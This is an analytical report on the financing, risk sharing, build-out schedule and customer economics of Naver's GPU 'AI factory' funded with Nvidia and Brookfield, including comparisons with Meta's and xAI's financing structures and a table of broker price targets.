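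The agency planned to look closely at the final contract, the accounting treatment and the division of risk. It paid particular attention to Nvidia. In its June filing, Naver had mentioned sharing revenue and business risks with Nvidia, but it changed that wording in July, and 하 and 송 wanted to see the terms of the final contracts. The analyst in Edaily's report, however, expected Nvidia to act as a backstop if demand or the resale value of GPUs fell. So far, Naver is the only company known to have guaranteed Naver Cloud's payments.

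In July, 하 and 송 expected that Naver would not have to borrow the full $9 billion directly, but they could not rule out that much of the economic burden would still fall on it. The October contract made that more likely, through the guarantee and the consolidation of AssetCo. Korea Ratings does not appear to have published a new assessment since then. Its July comment is therefore little reassurance about the guarantee, which Naver had not yet announced.

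## What do Nvidia and Brookfield get out of it?

Nvidia has invested $1 billion in the project and stands to sell it several billion dollars' worth of equipment. It also now owns 4.13% of Naver. Brookfield gets a project that it can fund mostly with borrowed money and whose fees Naver has guaranteed. Nvidia could do well even if the AI factory disappoints, but Brookfield's return depends much more on how the factory performs, unless the contract sets a high minimum fee.

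### Nvidia's shares in Naver

Nvidia's purchase was Naver's first sale of new shares to a chosen investor in 22 years, according to Lee (2026), *NVIDIA Becomes Naver’s Third-Largest Shareholder… Forms Strategic Alliance Through AI Factory Stake*. In June, 최 still thought a large share issue was unlikely.

Nvidia paid 204,500 won a share. 하 and 송 list a reference price of 204,276 won, based on recent trading, and no discount. The issue price was about 1.4% below the last close before the announcement, according to The Investor's *Nvidia to become No. 3 shareholder as Naver pursues Brookfield-arranged financing*. Naver's shares rose on the news and closed at 225,000 won on 27 July, 10% above the issue price.

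The companies had fixed the share price in won but the investment in dollars. When the won rose, $1 billion bought 6.56 million shares instead of 7.24 million, and Nvidia's expected stake fell from 4.54% to 4.13%. Nvidia still became the third-largest shareholder, behind South Korea's National Pension Service and the American asset manager BlackRock, which held 9.49% and 7.09% in August. Lee Hae-jin's stake was expected to fall from 4.03% to about 3.8%. 정 recalls that in November 2025, when another deal was going to reduce Lee's stake, Lee said that the business came before his shareholding.

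The new shares reduced every existing shareholder's portion of Naver by about 4%. To soften this, Naver cancelled 4.9 million treasury shares (shares it had bought back and kept) on 3 August, worth about 1.02 trillion won. That was three quarters of the number Nvidia eventually bought, so the total number of issued shares rose by only about 1%.

That makes the offset look larger than it was. As The Investor points out, treasury shares carry no votes, and they receive no dividends, so cancelling them gave existing shareholders no extra votes or income. It did stop Naver from selling those shares later and diluting its shareholders again.

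Nvidia paid on 6 November, a week late, but nothing suggests it had doubts. Naver had already met its condition when 이데일리's *엔비디아 내달 6일 네이버 3대 주주로* (2026) reported the delay.

Neither company appears to have announced a seat for Nvidia on Naver's board or a lock-up, which would stop Nvidia from selling its shares for a set period. Under South Korean company law, a shareholder with 3% can call for a shareholders' meeting and propose resolutions, but Nvidia would need many other votes to pass a resolution. Nvidia probably has more influence over Naver through its chips than through its shares.

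### Is Nvidia paying for its own sales?

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Critics mainly worry that these sales can look like evidence of demand even though the supplier has paid for some of them, and that if demand falls, the supplier loses both the sales and the value of its investment.

Jin reported for Reuters that Nvidia has made many such investments, including $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. The Naver deal is similar, because Naver has set aside all of Nvidia's money for the AI factory, which will run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also did not have to pay until Naver had secured at least $9 billion from elsewhere, much of which AssetCo would spend on Nvidia's products.

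The companies have not published how much of the $9 billion will go on chips. The budget is about $90,000 for each of the roughly 100,000 GPUs planned, but it also has to cover data centre equipment. If 60% to 80% of the budget went to Nvidia, which is only an assumption, its sales from the deal would be $5.4 billion to $7.2 billion.

If Naver also spent the entire $1 billion on Nvidia's products, Nvidia's own money would pay for 12% to 16% of its sales to the project. The real figure should be lower, because Naver has to pay for data centre sites too.

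Most of the money isn't circular. South Korean lenders are providing the largest part, and the AI factory's first customer has signed a contract worth about $1.5 billion. Some of Brookfield's contribution could come indirectly from Nvidia, which is a founding partner in its AI infrastructure programme. But Brookfield's side is expected to put in only about 15% of the project's cost, so any Nvidia money in it would be a small share of the total. It would matter more if the AI factory's customers turned out to be paying with money Nvidia had invested in them.

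Nvidia's incentives are a bigger concern. In recent years its gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of making the products, has been around 70% or higher. At 70%, Nvidia would earn back its $1 billion on the first $1.4 billion of sales to AssetCo, about a sixth of AssetCo's budget, even if its Naver shares became worthless. It could therefore profit from an AI factory that was a bad investment for everyone else, so its decision to invest is weak evidence that the project will make money.

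This calculation assumes that Nvidia would not otherwise have made those sales. But *Naver Makes a $10 Billion Bet on AI Infrastructure* (Lee, July 2026) described a global shortage of GPUs, and during a shortage Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else. Nvidia would then gain less from the extra sales than from having another large customer.

That may be very valuable to Nvidia. The five largest American buyers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) were expected to spend roughly $800 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026). Some of them also design their own AI chips. Jin notes that Huang's campaign to have countries build their own AI infrastructure could make Nvidia less dependent on these companies. Nishball, Cheang and Fong's *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (2026) also describes wider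 access to computing as Nvidia's objective.

Naver could also become a much larger customer for Nvidia. *엔비디아가 열어준 자금줄···네이버 90조 AI 팩토리 플랜 '순항'* (정, 2026) reports that some estimates put the cost of Naver's full 1 GW plan at up to 90 trillion won. It also reports that analysts expected Nvidia to be an "anchor investor" whose presence would attract others. Nvidia would sell more chips with each further stage that those investors funded.

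### How much risk does Nvidia share?

As Lee argued in July, Nvidia will share in the AI factory's success or failure as a Naver shareholder, but only slightly. If the AI factory reduced Naver's value by 1 trillion won, Nvidia's 4.13% stake would lose about 41 billion won ($31 million), far less than Nvidia's likely profit on the chips.

In June, Naver and Nvidia presented a closer partnership that would also cover finding customers and raising capital, according to Digital Today. When Naver changed its wording on shared risk in July, Naver Cloud was still discussing an "AI Compute Partnership" that would have made Nvidia a joint business partner. Neither company appears to have announced an agreement since.

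Nvidia has been willing to take more risk elsewhere. Under a separate plan for Wall Street investors to lend against GPUs and data centres, it would bear at least 25% of the risk that the chips lose value, according to a Financial Times report cited by Edaily. If those chips ended up worth $2 billion less than the lenders expected, Nvidia would cover at least $500 million of the loss. It has not announced a similar promise to AssetCo's lenders.

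Naver also needs Nvidia to keep supplying it with new chips. On 12 November, 유 (2026) warned in *네이버, 1.3조 투자 확보에도···'엔비디아 동맹'에 드리운 그림자* that controversy around Huang, who had led Nvidia's side of the partnership, made future supply and cooperation less certain. Huang resigned that month but returned as chief executive on 23 November (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026). His return makes Nvidia less likely to change its policy towards Naver suddenly.

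### What Brookfield could earn, and lose

Brookfield already manages $100 billion of AI infrastructure assets, including data centres, computing, chip manufacturing and power plants. Separately, it hopes to invest up to $100 billion through its programme with Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority, a state investment fund.

The AI Infrastructure Fund, which is setting up AssetCo, is at the centre of that programme. At the launch, Brookfield set a target of $10 billion for the fund's own capital and planned to reach $100 billion by adding loans and money from other investors. AssetCo follows the same approach. The fund is expected to contribute about 1.9 trillion won ($1.4 billion), roughly a seventh of its $10 billion target, so Brookfield has much less to lose than the $9 billion headline suggests.

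Borrowing increases Brookfield's possible profit relative to its investment. Naver expects Naver Cloud to pay AssetCo 18.74 trillion won. If AssetCo receives all of it in equal amounts over six years and repays 10.7 trillion won of loans at 7% interest, the lenders would receive about 13.5 trillion won. That would leave 5.3 trillion won for Brookfield, almost three times its investment, although AssetCo's taxes and running costs could use up much of it.

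The same debt makes Brookfield vulnerable to a fairly small shortfall in fees. If the fees were 20% below the estimate, AssetCo would receive 15 trillion won and owe 13.5 trillion of it to the lenders. Brookfield would get back about 1.5 trillion of its 1.9 trillion, unless a minimum fee made up the difference.

Ageing chips could cause such a shortfall. As Nvidia brings out faster models, customers will probably pay less to use older ones, and a fee linked to revenue would fall too. Naver's guarantee would not cover the difference, because it applies to the fees Naver Cloud owes, not the fees Brookfield had hoped for. 하 and 송 mention falling prices and rapid changes of chip generation among the risks of the business.

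After six years AssetCo will still own the chips, but Brookfield may not need them to be worth much. In the first example, Brookfield makes its profit before any equipment is sold. If AssetCo then sold everything for a tenth of the project's 12.6 trillion won cost, it would receive another 1.3 trillion won. Nvidia's interests differ from Brookfield's here, since the new chips Nvidia sells will make AssetCo's older ones less valuable.

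### More than a source of money?

The practical help Flatt offered in September would include buying equipment and infrastructure and finding customers, according to Financial News. Other global investors had been interested in the project, but Naver chose Brookfield mainly for its ability to secure physical assets such as data centres and power, according to *Naver and NVIDIA Form $10 Billion AI Alliance* (Han, 2026).

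Brookfield's experience with land and electricity may not add much in the first phase. Naver already has a data centre at Sejong and years of experience running GPUs, and Nvidia is supplying both the chips and the design. Brookfield's experience would be more useful if Naver expanded to other sites or abroad.

Help with customers could make a difference sooner. Brookfield has a good reason to provide it, because AssetCo's fee depends on revenue. But a high minimum fee would weaken that incentive, since Brookfield would receive most of its money even if the equipment were idle.

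### Does Naver carry all the risk?

In a July article for the Korean news outlet Newspim, 정 wrote that Nvidia would sell GPUs and Brookfield would collect interest, while Naver would bear the risk and the repayments.

This is largely right about Nvidia. Nvidia will probably be paid when AssetCo buys the chips, while Naver Cloud will pay fees on them for six years. The argument about Naver became stronger in October, when Naver guaranteed those fees.

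정's description is less fair to Brookfield. The banks will collect interest and have to be paid before Brookfield earns anything. Brookfield would be in roughly the position 정 described only if the contract set a high minimum fee.

In return for its risk, Naver avoids the upfront cost of the GPUs and, if the AI factory does well, keeps whatever remains after the fee and its own costs. After the contract, 유 thought that long-term profits would depend on finding outside customers. On the published terms, Naver probably has the most to lose of the three companies, but it could gain a large new business.

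### How it compares with Meta's and xAI's deals

Other AI companies have also used separate companies to own expensive equipment or buildings. In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with the American investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre campus in Louisiana. The same month, Bloomberg reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, planned to raise $20 billion through a special purpose company that would buy Nvidia GPUs and rent them to xAI. The table uses the terms Meta announced and Bloomberg reported at the time.

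| | Naver | Meta (Hyperion) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the separate company owns | GPUs and data centre equipment | Buildings, power and cooling systems | GPUs |
| Who owns that company | Brookfield's side, 100% | Blue Owl's funds, 80%; Meta, 20% | Outside investors, including Nvidia |
| How long the user has to pay | Six years for each tranche | Four years at first, with options to extend | Five years |
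| What protects the investors | Naver's guarantee of the fees, until the end of 2034 | Meta's guarantee of the property's value, up to a limit, for 16 years | Mainly the GPUs, which the lenders could seize |

Meta can leave Hyperion after four years, but if the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the difference, up to a limit. Naver has promised to cover fees but, as far as is known, has not guaranteed the chips' future value. This arrangement suits a project built around GPUs, which lose value much faster than buildings.

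xAI's plan left investors more exposed to the value of the chips, since the loans relied on the GPUs and not on a guarantee from xAI. It was also closer to circular financing in the strict sense. Nvidia planned to put up to $2 billion into the company that would buy its GPUs, so its investment would depend directly on those chips. At Naver, Nvidia's contribution is a similar tenth of the headline total, but it owns shares in a company that also makes money from search, shopping and advertising.

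The accounting differs too. Meta owns a fifth of the Hyperion venture but leaves the venture's debt out of its group accounts because it concluded that it does not control the venture. Naver will have to include all of AssetCo's debt in its group accounts, although it will own no stake in AssetCo.

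## What will be built, where, and by when?

Naver plans to have 55 MW of AI computing running in the first half of 2027, 100 MW by the end of that year and 200 MW in 2028. In July the companies said all 200 MW would be at GAK Sejong, Naver's largest data centre, but much of it will probably go into rented buildings at locations Naver has not disclosed. Naver has contracts for enough data centre capacity and has begun installing equipment at Sejong, but late chips or a shortage of liquid cooling could still delay the project.

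### The chips and the rooms that hold them

Naver plans to use Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, and its successor, Vera Rubin. Vera Rubin is a platform that combines Rubin GPUs with a general-purpose processor called Vera.

The main difference for building design is heat. An ordinary rack, the tall frame that holds servers, uses less than 10 kilowatts (kW), while a Vera Rubin rack uses more than 200 kW, according to 강 (2026), in *GPU 1008장 45평에”…네이버클라우드, '베라 루빈'에 맞춰 서버실 다시 짠다*. Air can still cool B300s, but it cannot easily carry away the heat from Vera Rubin. Naver Cloud will therefore adopt direct liquid cooling as the standard for new server rooms from 2027, with coolant flowing through plates on top of the chips.

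Liquid cooling also lets Naver Cloud fit 1,008 GPUs into about 150 square metres, compared with about 860 square metres for an air-cooled room, which needs aisles for hot and cold air. These figures come from a November press briefing covered in *네이버클라우드, "2030년 AI 팩토리 GW급 확대⋯2027년 55MW 가동* (최, 2026). Each liquid-cooled room needs 3.3 to 4 MW, so 200 MW would fill 50 to 60 of them, covering 7,500 to 9,000 square metres, a little more than a football pitch. The pumps, transformers and generators need space too, but power and cooling will limit the AI factory long before land does.

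Naver Cloud has tested liquid cooling at Sejong for about three years, measuring coolant pressure and flow, a company director said in an interview with 한 (2026), in *[AI 리더스] 네이버클라우드 "아시아 대표 AI 팩토리 기업 도약…글로벌 공략 박차*. It is also preparing for immersion cooling, in which whole servers sit in liquid, in case later chips run too hot for cold plates alone.

Another project is software that checks GPU load, temperature and cooling equipment every minute and recommends changes. Staff will have to approve each change, because a single wrong setting can heat the servers by 5 to 10 degrees. Naver Cloud has tested the software in simulations and wants to start using it at Sejong in the first quarter of 2027.

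### What DSX adds

Nvidia's DSX design covers the whole site, including the power supply, the building layout, the racks and the software that runs them. Planning these together matters more as racks become denser, since a mistake in the power or cooling system can leave expensive chips idle.

Power is hard to plan because demand jumps. The Naver Cloud director told 한 that when all the GPUs in a cluster start work at once, they can briefly draw 1.5 to 2 times their rated power. A 20 MW cluster could therefore need 30 to 40 MW. The operator can install spare capacity, use batteries to cover the peaks or start the jobs at different times, but each option costs money or reduces computing time.

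MaxLPS, a part of DSX, is meant to produce more tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, from each megawatt. A site that can't get more power can sell more only by producing more tokens from the same supply. NVIDIA promises the "lowest token cost" but has given no figure for Naver's site, so it is hard to tell how much the software will help.

Another part, DSX OS, monitors the equipment's condition and helps several customers share one AI factory. Naver needs this sharing because it wants to serve many customers, each with its own GPUs and no access to the others' data. In November, Naver Cloud was still researching how to combine Nvidia's design with its own cloud software to do this.

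Naver has around 100,000 GPUs in total but limited experience running them in very large clusters. The largest cluster it has run had about 4,000 GPUs, while the AI factory may need clusters of tens of thousands. Splitting the site among customers would keep some clusters smaller, but even the first customer's 20 MW could power 5,000 to 6,000 Vera Rubin GPUs.

### How many GPUs fit in 200 MW?

NVIDIA's estimate of 100,000 GPUs for 200 MW works out to 2 kW per GPU, but Naver Cloud's figures for a liquid-cooled room work out to 3.3 to 4 kW. At that rate, 200 MW would power only 50,000 to 61,000 GPUs.

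The two companies may be counting differently. Each Rubin GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, and Nvidia counted each piece as a GPU when it first presented the platform in 2025. If it did so again in July, 100,000 would mean about 50,000 complete GPUs, which would use 200 MW at 4 kW each. Neither company has explained the difference. *AI 팩토리, 보수적으로 추정해도 현재가치 19조* (최, 2026), a broker's forecast from June, assumed 400 GPUs per megawatt, or 80,000 in 200 MW, which falls between the two counts.

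The next table applies both ratios to Naver's schedule. The cost column spreads Brookfield's $9 billion evenly over 200 MW, or $45 million per megawatt.

| Target date | Total capacity | GPUs at 2 kW each | GPUs at 3.3–4 kW each | Cost at $45 million per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | 55 MW | 27,500 | 14,000–17,000 | $2.5 billion |
| End of 2027 | 100 MW | 50,000 | 25,000–31,000 | $4.5 billion |
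| 2028 | 200 MW | 100,000 | 50,000–61,000 | $9 billion |
| Later | 1,000 MW | 500,000 | 252,000–305,000 | $45 billion |

If the lower GPU counts are right, the budget is $147,000 to $179,000 per GPU instead of $90,000. Megawatts are therefore a safer measure of the project's size than GPU counts, at least until Naver publishes an order.

Other estimates put the cost per megawatt both above and below $45 million. In June, Naver expected to need $10 billion for the same 200 MW, or $50 million per megawatt. KB Kookmin Bank's later total of $9.45 billion works out at about $47 million per megawatt. In *NAVER Partners with NVIDIA to Enter the NeoCloud Market*, Kim (2026) reports that an analyst at Hana Securities thought the first 200 MW would need more than 8 trillion won, or more than about $27 million per megawatt at the exchange rate Kim used.

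These totals may not cover the same things. Brookfield's money will pay for GPUs and data centre infrastructure, but if Naver rents a building, the rent would cover the structure and power connection, and would come on top of the $9 billion.

### Is it all at Sejong?

GAK Sejong is roughly 120 km south of Seoul. It covers 290,000 square metres and should eventually reach 270 MW, according to *Naver raises 270m for AI data center project in Sejong* (Oladimeji, 2026). The first phase is already running, and in November 2025 Naver announced that it would build the second and third phases together.

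NAVER (2026) announced in July that the 200 MW expansion "will be built" at GAK Sejong. The expansion would use about three quarters of the site's planned capacity and leave 70 MW for everything else, including Naver's search engine and its own AI models.

Naver had given investors a different account the month before. According to 최's notes on those meetings, Naver was asked directly whether the capacity due in early 2027 included Sejong, and it said no, because all of that capacity would be leased. A new building at Sejong would take longer than Naver had expected because of the power supply, so Naver would rent space as well. It was looking at industrial areas in South Korea and at sites in Japan and Southeast Asia.

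Other brokers also expected Naver to lease the first 200 MW, but disagreed about which countries it would be in. Hana's analyst listed South Korea, Malaysia and Japan, and did not expect the Sejong expansion to add 200 to 300 MW until 2029 or 2030. Bernstein's *韩国互联网与Naver* (2026) mentioned only South Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver and Nvidia Forge AI Infrastructure Alliance... Building a Gigawatt-Scale AI Factory* (2026) described Sejong as a forward base from which Naver would expand its overseas infrastructure to 100 MW and then 200 MW. The brokers probably all relied on briefings from Naver, so their agreement on leasing adds little to what Naver told investors.

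Naver's later statements are more consistent with leasing than the July announcement is. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver* that the company had secured most of the floor space for 200 MW by August, and that on 12 November it told investors it had contracts for more data centre capacity than its 2028 target. Naver could have been counting agreements for power or construction at Sejong, but leases are the simpler explanation because a company does not normally need a contract to use its own building.

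Sejong will still be part of the project, since Naver Cloud said in late November that it was installing Vera Rubin equipment there. Most likely, Sejong will be the base and rented buildings will provide much of the 200 MW. Naver might put B300s in air-cooled rented rooms and keep Vera Rubin for rooms built for liquid cooling, though it has not announced such a split.

Naver told investors in June that short delays between a user and a data centre matter less for AI services than for many other services, which lets it choose sites mainly for their land and power.

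Leasing also carries a risk, because data centre leases often run for ten years or more, while Naver Cloud's payments on each tranche of equipment last six years. If demand fell, Naver could stop ordering GPUs but might still owe rent on the space it had reserved for them. By mid-November, Naver had contracted more than 200 MW of space and announced a customer for about 20 MW.

### After 200 MW

Naver has given different dates for reaching one gigawatt. In June it expected to need five or six years, which means 2031 or 2032. Naver Cloud's plan at the November briefing showed "gigawatt-scale" capacity by 2030. Earlier that month, Naver Cloud's director had said only that the expansion would depend on customer demand.

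The 2030 date looks ambitious. Naver would have to add about 800 MW in two years, four times what it plans to add in 2027 and 2028 together. Even under the plan that Hana's analyst described in June, Naver would reach only 600 to 800 MW by the end of 2030, with a new 300 MW site coming later. "Gigawatt-scale" could also mean a total somewhat below 1,000 MW.

Money is a bigger obstacle, because nobody has agreed to finance the other 800 MW. At $45 million per megawatt, it would cost $36 billion, four times Brookfield's limit. Hanwha Investment & Securities estimated that the full gigawatt would cost $50 billion to $60 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Launches External AI Factory Business... Growth Stock Narrative Restored [Click eStock]*.

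Much of that capacity could be abroad. Naver expects demand in South Korea to be too small to use a gigawatt and wants to work with partners overseas. In August it was in detailed talks in the Middle East and early talks in South America.

### What could delay it

A data centre can take less time to build than its grid connection. In June 2024 South Korea introduced grid impact assessments for new sites drawing 10 MW or more, partly to stop data centres from crowding into the Seoul area. Even the 55 MW first stage would far exceed that threshold if Naver built it as one new site.

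Renting space in a building that already has a connection avoids most of this wait, which is probably why Naver chose it for the first stage. Naver also told investors that South Korea had more spare power than countries where data centre demand had already surged. In August, Choi Soo-yeon listed power and land among the things Naver had prepared, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver "Building AI Factory with NVIDIA*. But the usefulness of a contract for 200 MW of capacity depends on when the power is available, and Naver has not published those dates.

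Naver said in June that it had obtained, or was pursuing, favourable terms for early access to Nvidia's newest products. Nvidia's shareholding gives it some reason to help, but it has much larger customers. In July, SK Group and Nvidia announced plans worth more than $500 billion that also rely on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. Vera Rubin needs HBM4, an advanced type of memory that only a few companies make, so a memory shortage could delay finished GPUs even if Nvidia had enough processors.

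The Naver Cloud director said some of Naver's competitors have missed delivery dates because they looked for GPUs and data centres only after signing a customer. Naver has reduced this risk for buildings by contracting the space early. It has less protection on chips, because it also wants to confirm demand before bringing in equipment. The first stage leaves little time for a late delivery. Naver aims to launch a month after delivery, so the last equipment for the 55 MW would have to arrive by about the end of May 2027.

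A rented building may have enough power but the wrong cooling. One of Naver Cloud's engineers explained at the November briefing that converting an air-cooled room to liquid cooling means reworking its power and cooling systems. Naver could use B300s in air-cooled rooms at first, but this would make it harder to offer every customer the newest chips. Building new rooms for liquid cooling avoids the conversion but takes longer than moving into a finished room.

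### What has started

In April 2026, before Brookfield joined the project, South Korea's Financial Services Commission approved a public loan of 400 billion won (about $270 million) for the expansion of GAK Sejong. W.Media's *Naver receives 400 billion won to expand its AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the loan will pay for expanding the data centre and installing new GPU servers, partly to improve Naver's own language model and search engine.

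That makes the work at Sejong harder to interpret. In July, *Naver, NVIDIA, and Brookfield to Invest $10 Billion* (Kim, 2026) described the AI factory as already under construction there, three months before Brookfield had a binding obligation to fund anything. Some of the Vera Rubin equipment Naver Cloud is now installing may be for Naver's own services rather than the AI factory's customers. AssetCo's first equipment order would be better evidence that the 55 MW is on schedule, but Naver does not appear to have announced one.

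## Who will buy the computing, and will the income cover the payments?

Naver has announced one customer, an American company that will pay about 2 trillion won for a tenth of the capacity planned for 2028. That is slightly more than Naver Cloud can expect to owe on the equipment over six years, but not enough to also cover electricity, staff and buildings. The customer has signed up for only four or five years. Unless its payments for the equipment fall when revenue does, Naver Cloud will need to rent the chips out again to make a profit on them.

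### The first contract

The customer, an inference company, has agreed to take about 20 MW for four or five years, depending on whether the chips are B300 or Vera Rubin. Naver expects 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) in total revenue over that period, starting in the first half of 2027. A report on 20 November still did not name the customer, and Naver does not appear to have done so since.

Choi Soo-yeon told investors on 12 November that Naver had found customers for its "initial volume" in 2027, as 정 reported. She can't have meant all of that year's capacity, because the contract would fill just over a third of the 55 MW due by mid-2027 and a fifth of the 100 MW due by that December.

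Kim Hee-cheol, the finance chief, expects talks with more than ten other companies to produce further contracts one by one. In June, Naver said customers wanted a combined total of more than 200 MW, according to The Asia Business Daily. Five months later, it had signed contracts for a tenth of that. Large contracts take time to negotiate, so the gap doesn't show that demand is weak. But customers can request capacity without committing to buy it, so their requests are much weaker evidence of demand than signed contracts.

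Choi said the contract confirmed "actual market demand", Lee reported in The Korea Times. The contract shows that one foreign company will pay Naver for computing. Choi wants Naver to have both long contracts with large customers and sales to fast-growing AI companies, so that it depends less on any single customer.

### Income against payments

The first contract brings in 20 billion won per megawatt a year if it lasts five years, or 25 billion if it lasts four. The payments, 18.74 trillion won of guaranteed fees for 200 MW over six years, come to about 15.6 billion won per megawatt a year.

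Six years of payments for 20 MW come to about 1.87 trillion won, which leaves about 126 billion won of the 2 trillion won in contracted income. Electricity alone could use that up. At an assumed price of 180 won per kilowatt-hour, running 20 MW constantly would cost about 32 billion won a year, or 158 billion won over five years.

The contract may turn out worse than it first looks because Naver Cloud's payments could continue after the income ends. Under a five-year contract, Naver Cloud would receive 400 billion won a year and pay AssetCo about 312 billion. In the sixth year, it could owe another 312 billion with no customer for the equipment.

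The table shows how much Naver Cloud's six-year result, in billions of won, depends on that last stretch. It assumes that running the 20 MW costs 60 billion won a year, including electricity, rent, staff and repairs, and nothing while the equipment is idle. "Fixed" means Naver Cloud pays 312 billion won every year whatever it earns. "Revenue-linked" means it pays a constant share of revenue, set so that six full years at the first customer's price would result in the same total payments.

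| After the first customer leaves | Five-year contract, fixed | Five-year contract, revenue-linked | Four-year contract, fixed | Four-year contract, revenue-linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment stays idle | −174 | +138 | −114 | +511 |
| New customer pays half the price | −34 | +122 | +266 | +578 |
| New customer pays the same price | +166 | +166 | +766 | +766 |

The real contract mixes four-year and five-year terms, so its result should fall somewhere between the two. For the same 2 trillion won, Naver is better off with the four-year term, because it gets the money sooner and has two years left to earn more instead of one. With fixed payments, it would need another 234 billion won from later customers to break even. It would have to charge them 59% of the original price in the one year left after a five-year contract, or 23% in the two years left after a four-year contract.

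The revenue-linked columns never show a loss, so the undisclosed minimum fee matters a great deal. But with a pure revenue share, Naver Cloud would keep only 22% of what customers paid in the five-year case. If the price fell by half, that share would no longer cover the running costs. Naver Cloud would then do better to switch the machines off, while Brookfield would want them to run at almost any price. The companies had good reason to deal with this in the contract, perhaps by letting AssetCo's share fall along with the price.

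Several other things could change the result:

- **The chips.** B300 and Vera Rubin equipment probably costs different amounts per megawatt, so the payments on this tranche may be above or below the average.
- **Tax.** If the 18.74 trillion won includes 10% value-added tax, which businesses can normally reclaim, the real payments on 20 MW would be about 170 billion won lower.
- **Currency.** An American customer may well pay in dollars. If Naver Cloud owes its fees in won, another rise in the won like this autumn's 9% would remove about 180 billion won of income, more than the whole surplus before running costs.
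- **Other funding.** Naver could buy some of the equipment with Nvidia's money. Naver Cloud would then owe AssetCo less, but Naver would have paid for those chips itself.

### Why an operating profit in 2027 would prove little

Naver expects the AI factory to make an operating profit in its first year. It could plausibly do so and the project could still lose money later, partly because the years without a customer come last.

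Consolidation also helps operating profit, because the group accounts record depreciation instead of the fees to AssetCo. Spread over six years, depreciation would be about 10.5 billion won per megawatt a year, a third less than the estimated fees. Part of the difference is loan interest, which companies deduct after calculating operating profit.

On the five-year figures, the first contract would add about 130 billion won a year to the group's operating profit but leave Naver Cloud with only about 28 billion after it pays its fees. Naver Cloud's own accounts, or the net profit that belongs to Naver's shareholders, are therefore a better guide than group operating profit to whether the project pays for itself.

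### Who will want the chips in 2031?

If the first customer starts in the first half of 2027, its contract will end in 2031 or 2032. By then, the B300 and the first Vera Rubin chips will be competing with much more efficient equipment, because Nvidia's published plans include two further generations by 2028.

The first contract's price works out to about $3.40 to $4.30 per GPU per hour if each megawatt runs 500 GPUs, as Nvidia's count implies. It would be $5.60 to $8.60 if each megawatt runs 250 to 300 GPUs, as Naver Cloud's own room designs imply. The gap between these estimates makes it hard to compare Naver's price with those of other sellers.

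Prices could fall as they did for the H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023. Cloud companies charged around $8 an hour for it when it was scarce, and by 2025 many were charging $2 to $3. If prices fell that much again, Naver Cloud would lose money on a five-year contract with fixed payments, but would roughly break even or do better on a four-year one.

But prices have also risen. In January 2026 Amazon Web Services raised the price of reserving an H200 chip, a model that had reached customers in 2024, by about 15%, to around $5 an hour. When computing is short, customers will pay more for a chip even after a faster one has come out. Naver would need a similar shortage in 2031, however, and nobody can forecast the market that far ahead with much confidence.

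Companies that own GPUs disagree about how long the chips last. CoreWeave, an American company that rents them out, spreads their cost over six years. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, because AI technology was developing faster. These are accounting estimates, and a longer one makes yearly profits look higher. Still, Amazon's change suggests that GPUs are far from certain to earn a good price in their sixth year.

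Old chips can be worth running even if they are slower than new ones. With fixed payments, Naver Cloud would owe the fees anyway, so any income above the running costs would reduce its loss. In the example's five-year case, any price above 15% of the original would do this. Naver Cloud seems likely to find some user for five-year-old chips, but finding one who will pay 59% of the original price is much harder.

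In August, after cheaper and more efficient AI models had appeared, Choi addressed the worry about demand. She argued that businesses will use AI more as each calculation becomes cheaper, so total demand for computing will rise, 정 reported. That has been roughly true of the industry so far. But even if total demand keeps rising, the extra demand could go to newer chips.

Local competition may also make reletting harder, because customers would have alternatives to Naver. *네이버 'AI 베팅' 통할까* (성, 2026) quotes Lee Hyo-jin, an analyst at Meritz Securities, as saying that several global operators were entering South Korea's data centre market and that well-funded domestic companies were waiting to join them. Lee's main point was that investors would have alternatives to Naver's shares.

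### Will the customer last that long?

The calculation assumes that the customer pays for the full term of its contract. If the customer stopped paying after two years of a five-year contract, Naver Cloud would have received about 800 billion won and could still owe about 1.25 trillion won over the following four years.

The customer would pay $300 million to $375 million a year, a large commitment for anyone except the biggest technology companies. The American inference company Baseten raised $300 million from investors in January 2026, about half of it reportedly from Nvidia. Nothing links Baseten to Naver's contract, but the full $300 million would cover at most one year of these payments.

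An inference company is exposed to the same price falls as Naver. It rents GPUs at an agreed price and sells the output of AI models, and its competitors can cut their prices when they get newer chips. If its old contract costs more than the market price, it has a reason to renegotiate, and a financially weak company may have to. Naver would therefore be most likely to lose customers when market prices are low and replacements are hardest to find.

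Naver could reduce this risk in ordinary ways, such as a deposit, payment in advance or a guarantee from a stronger company, but it has not disclosed whether it has any of these. The contract would be safer than it looks from these figures if the customer is much stronger than Baseten was, but outsiders can't judge that until Naver names the customer.

### What the analysts assumed

Brokers value the AI factory differently mainly because they make different assumptions about customers and the gigawatt expansion. Their ratings are less informative. In the year to June 2026, for example, 96% of Kiwoom Securities' ratings were "Buy" and 0.5% were "Sell".

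| Broker | Date (2026) | Target price (won) | Main assumption or concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanwha | 9 June | 300,000 | Demand above 200 MW gives Naver power over prices |
| DS | 9 June | 450,000 | Naver's plan is now detailed enough to forecast revenue |
| Kiwoom | 9 June | 320,000 | Revenue growth may not last beyond the medium term |
| KB | 28 July | 330,000 | Large customers are close to signing and Nvidia will share the risk |
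| Kiwoom | 14 August | 320,000 | 1 GW in 2032, with a 15% profit margin |
| SK | November | 260,000, down from 320,000 | Setup costs will limit profits at first |
| Meritz | November | 270,000, down from 330,000 | Existing profits will fall before the new business pays |
| Samsung | November | 230,000 | The main platforms may not recover even in 2027 |

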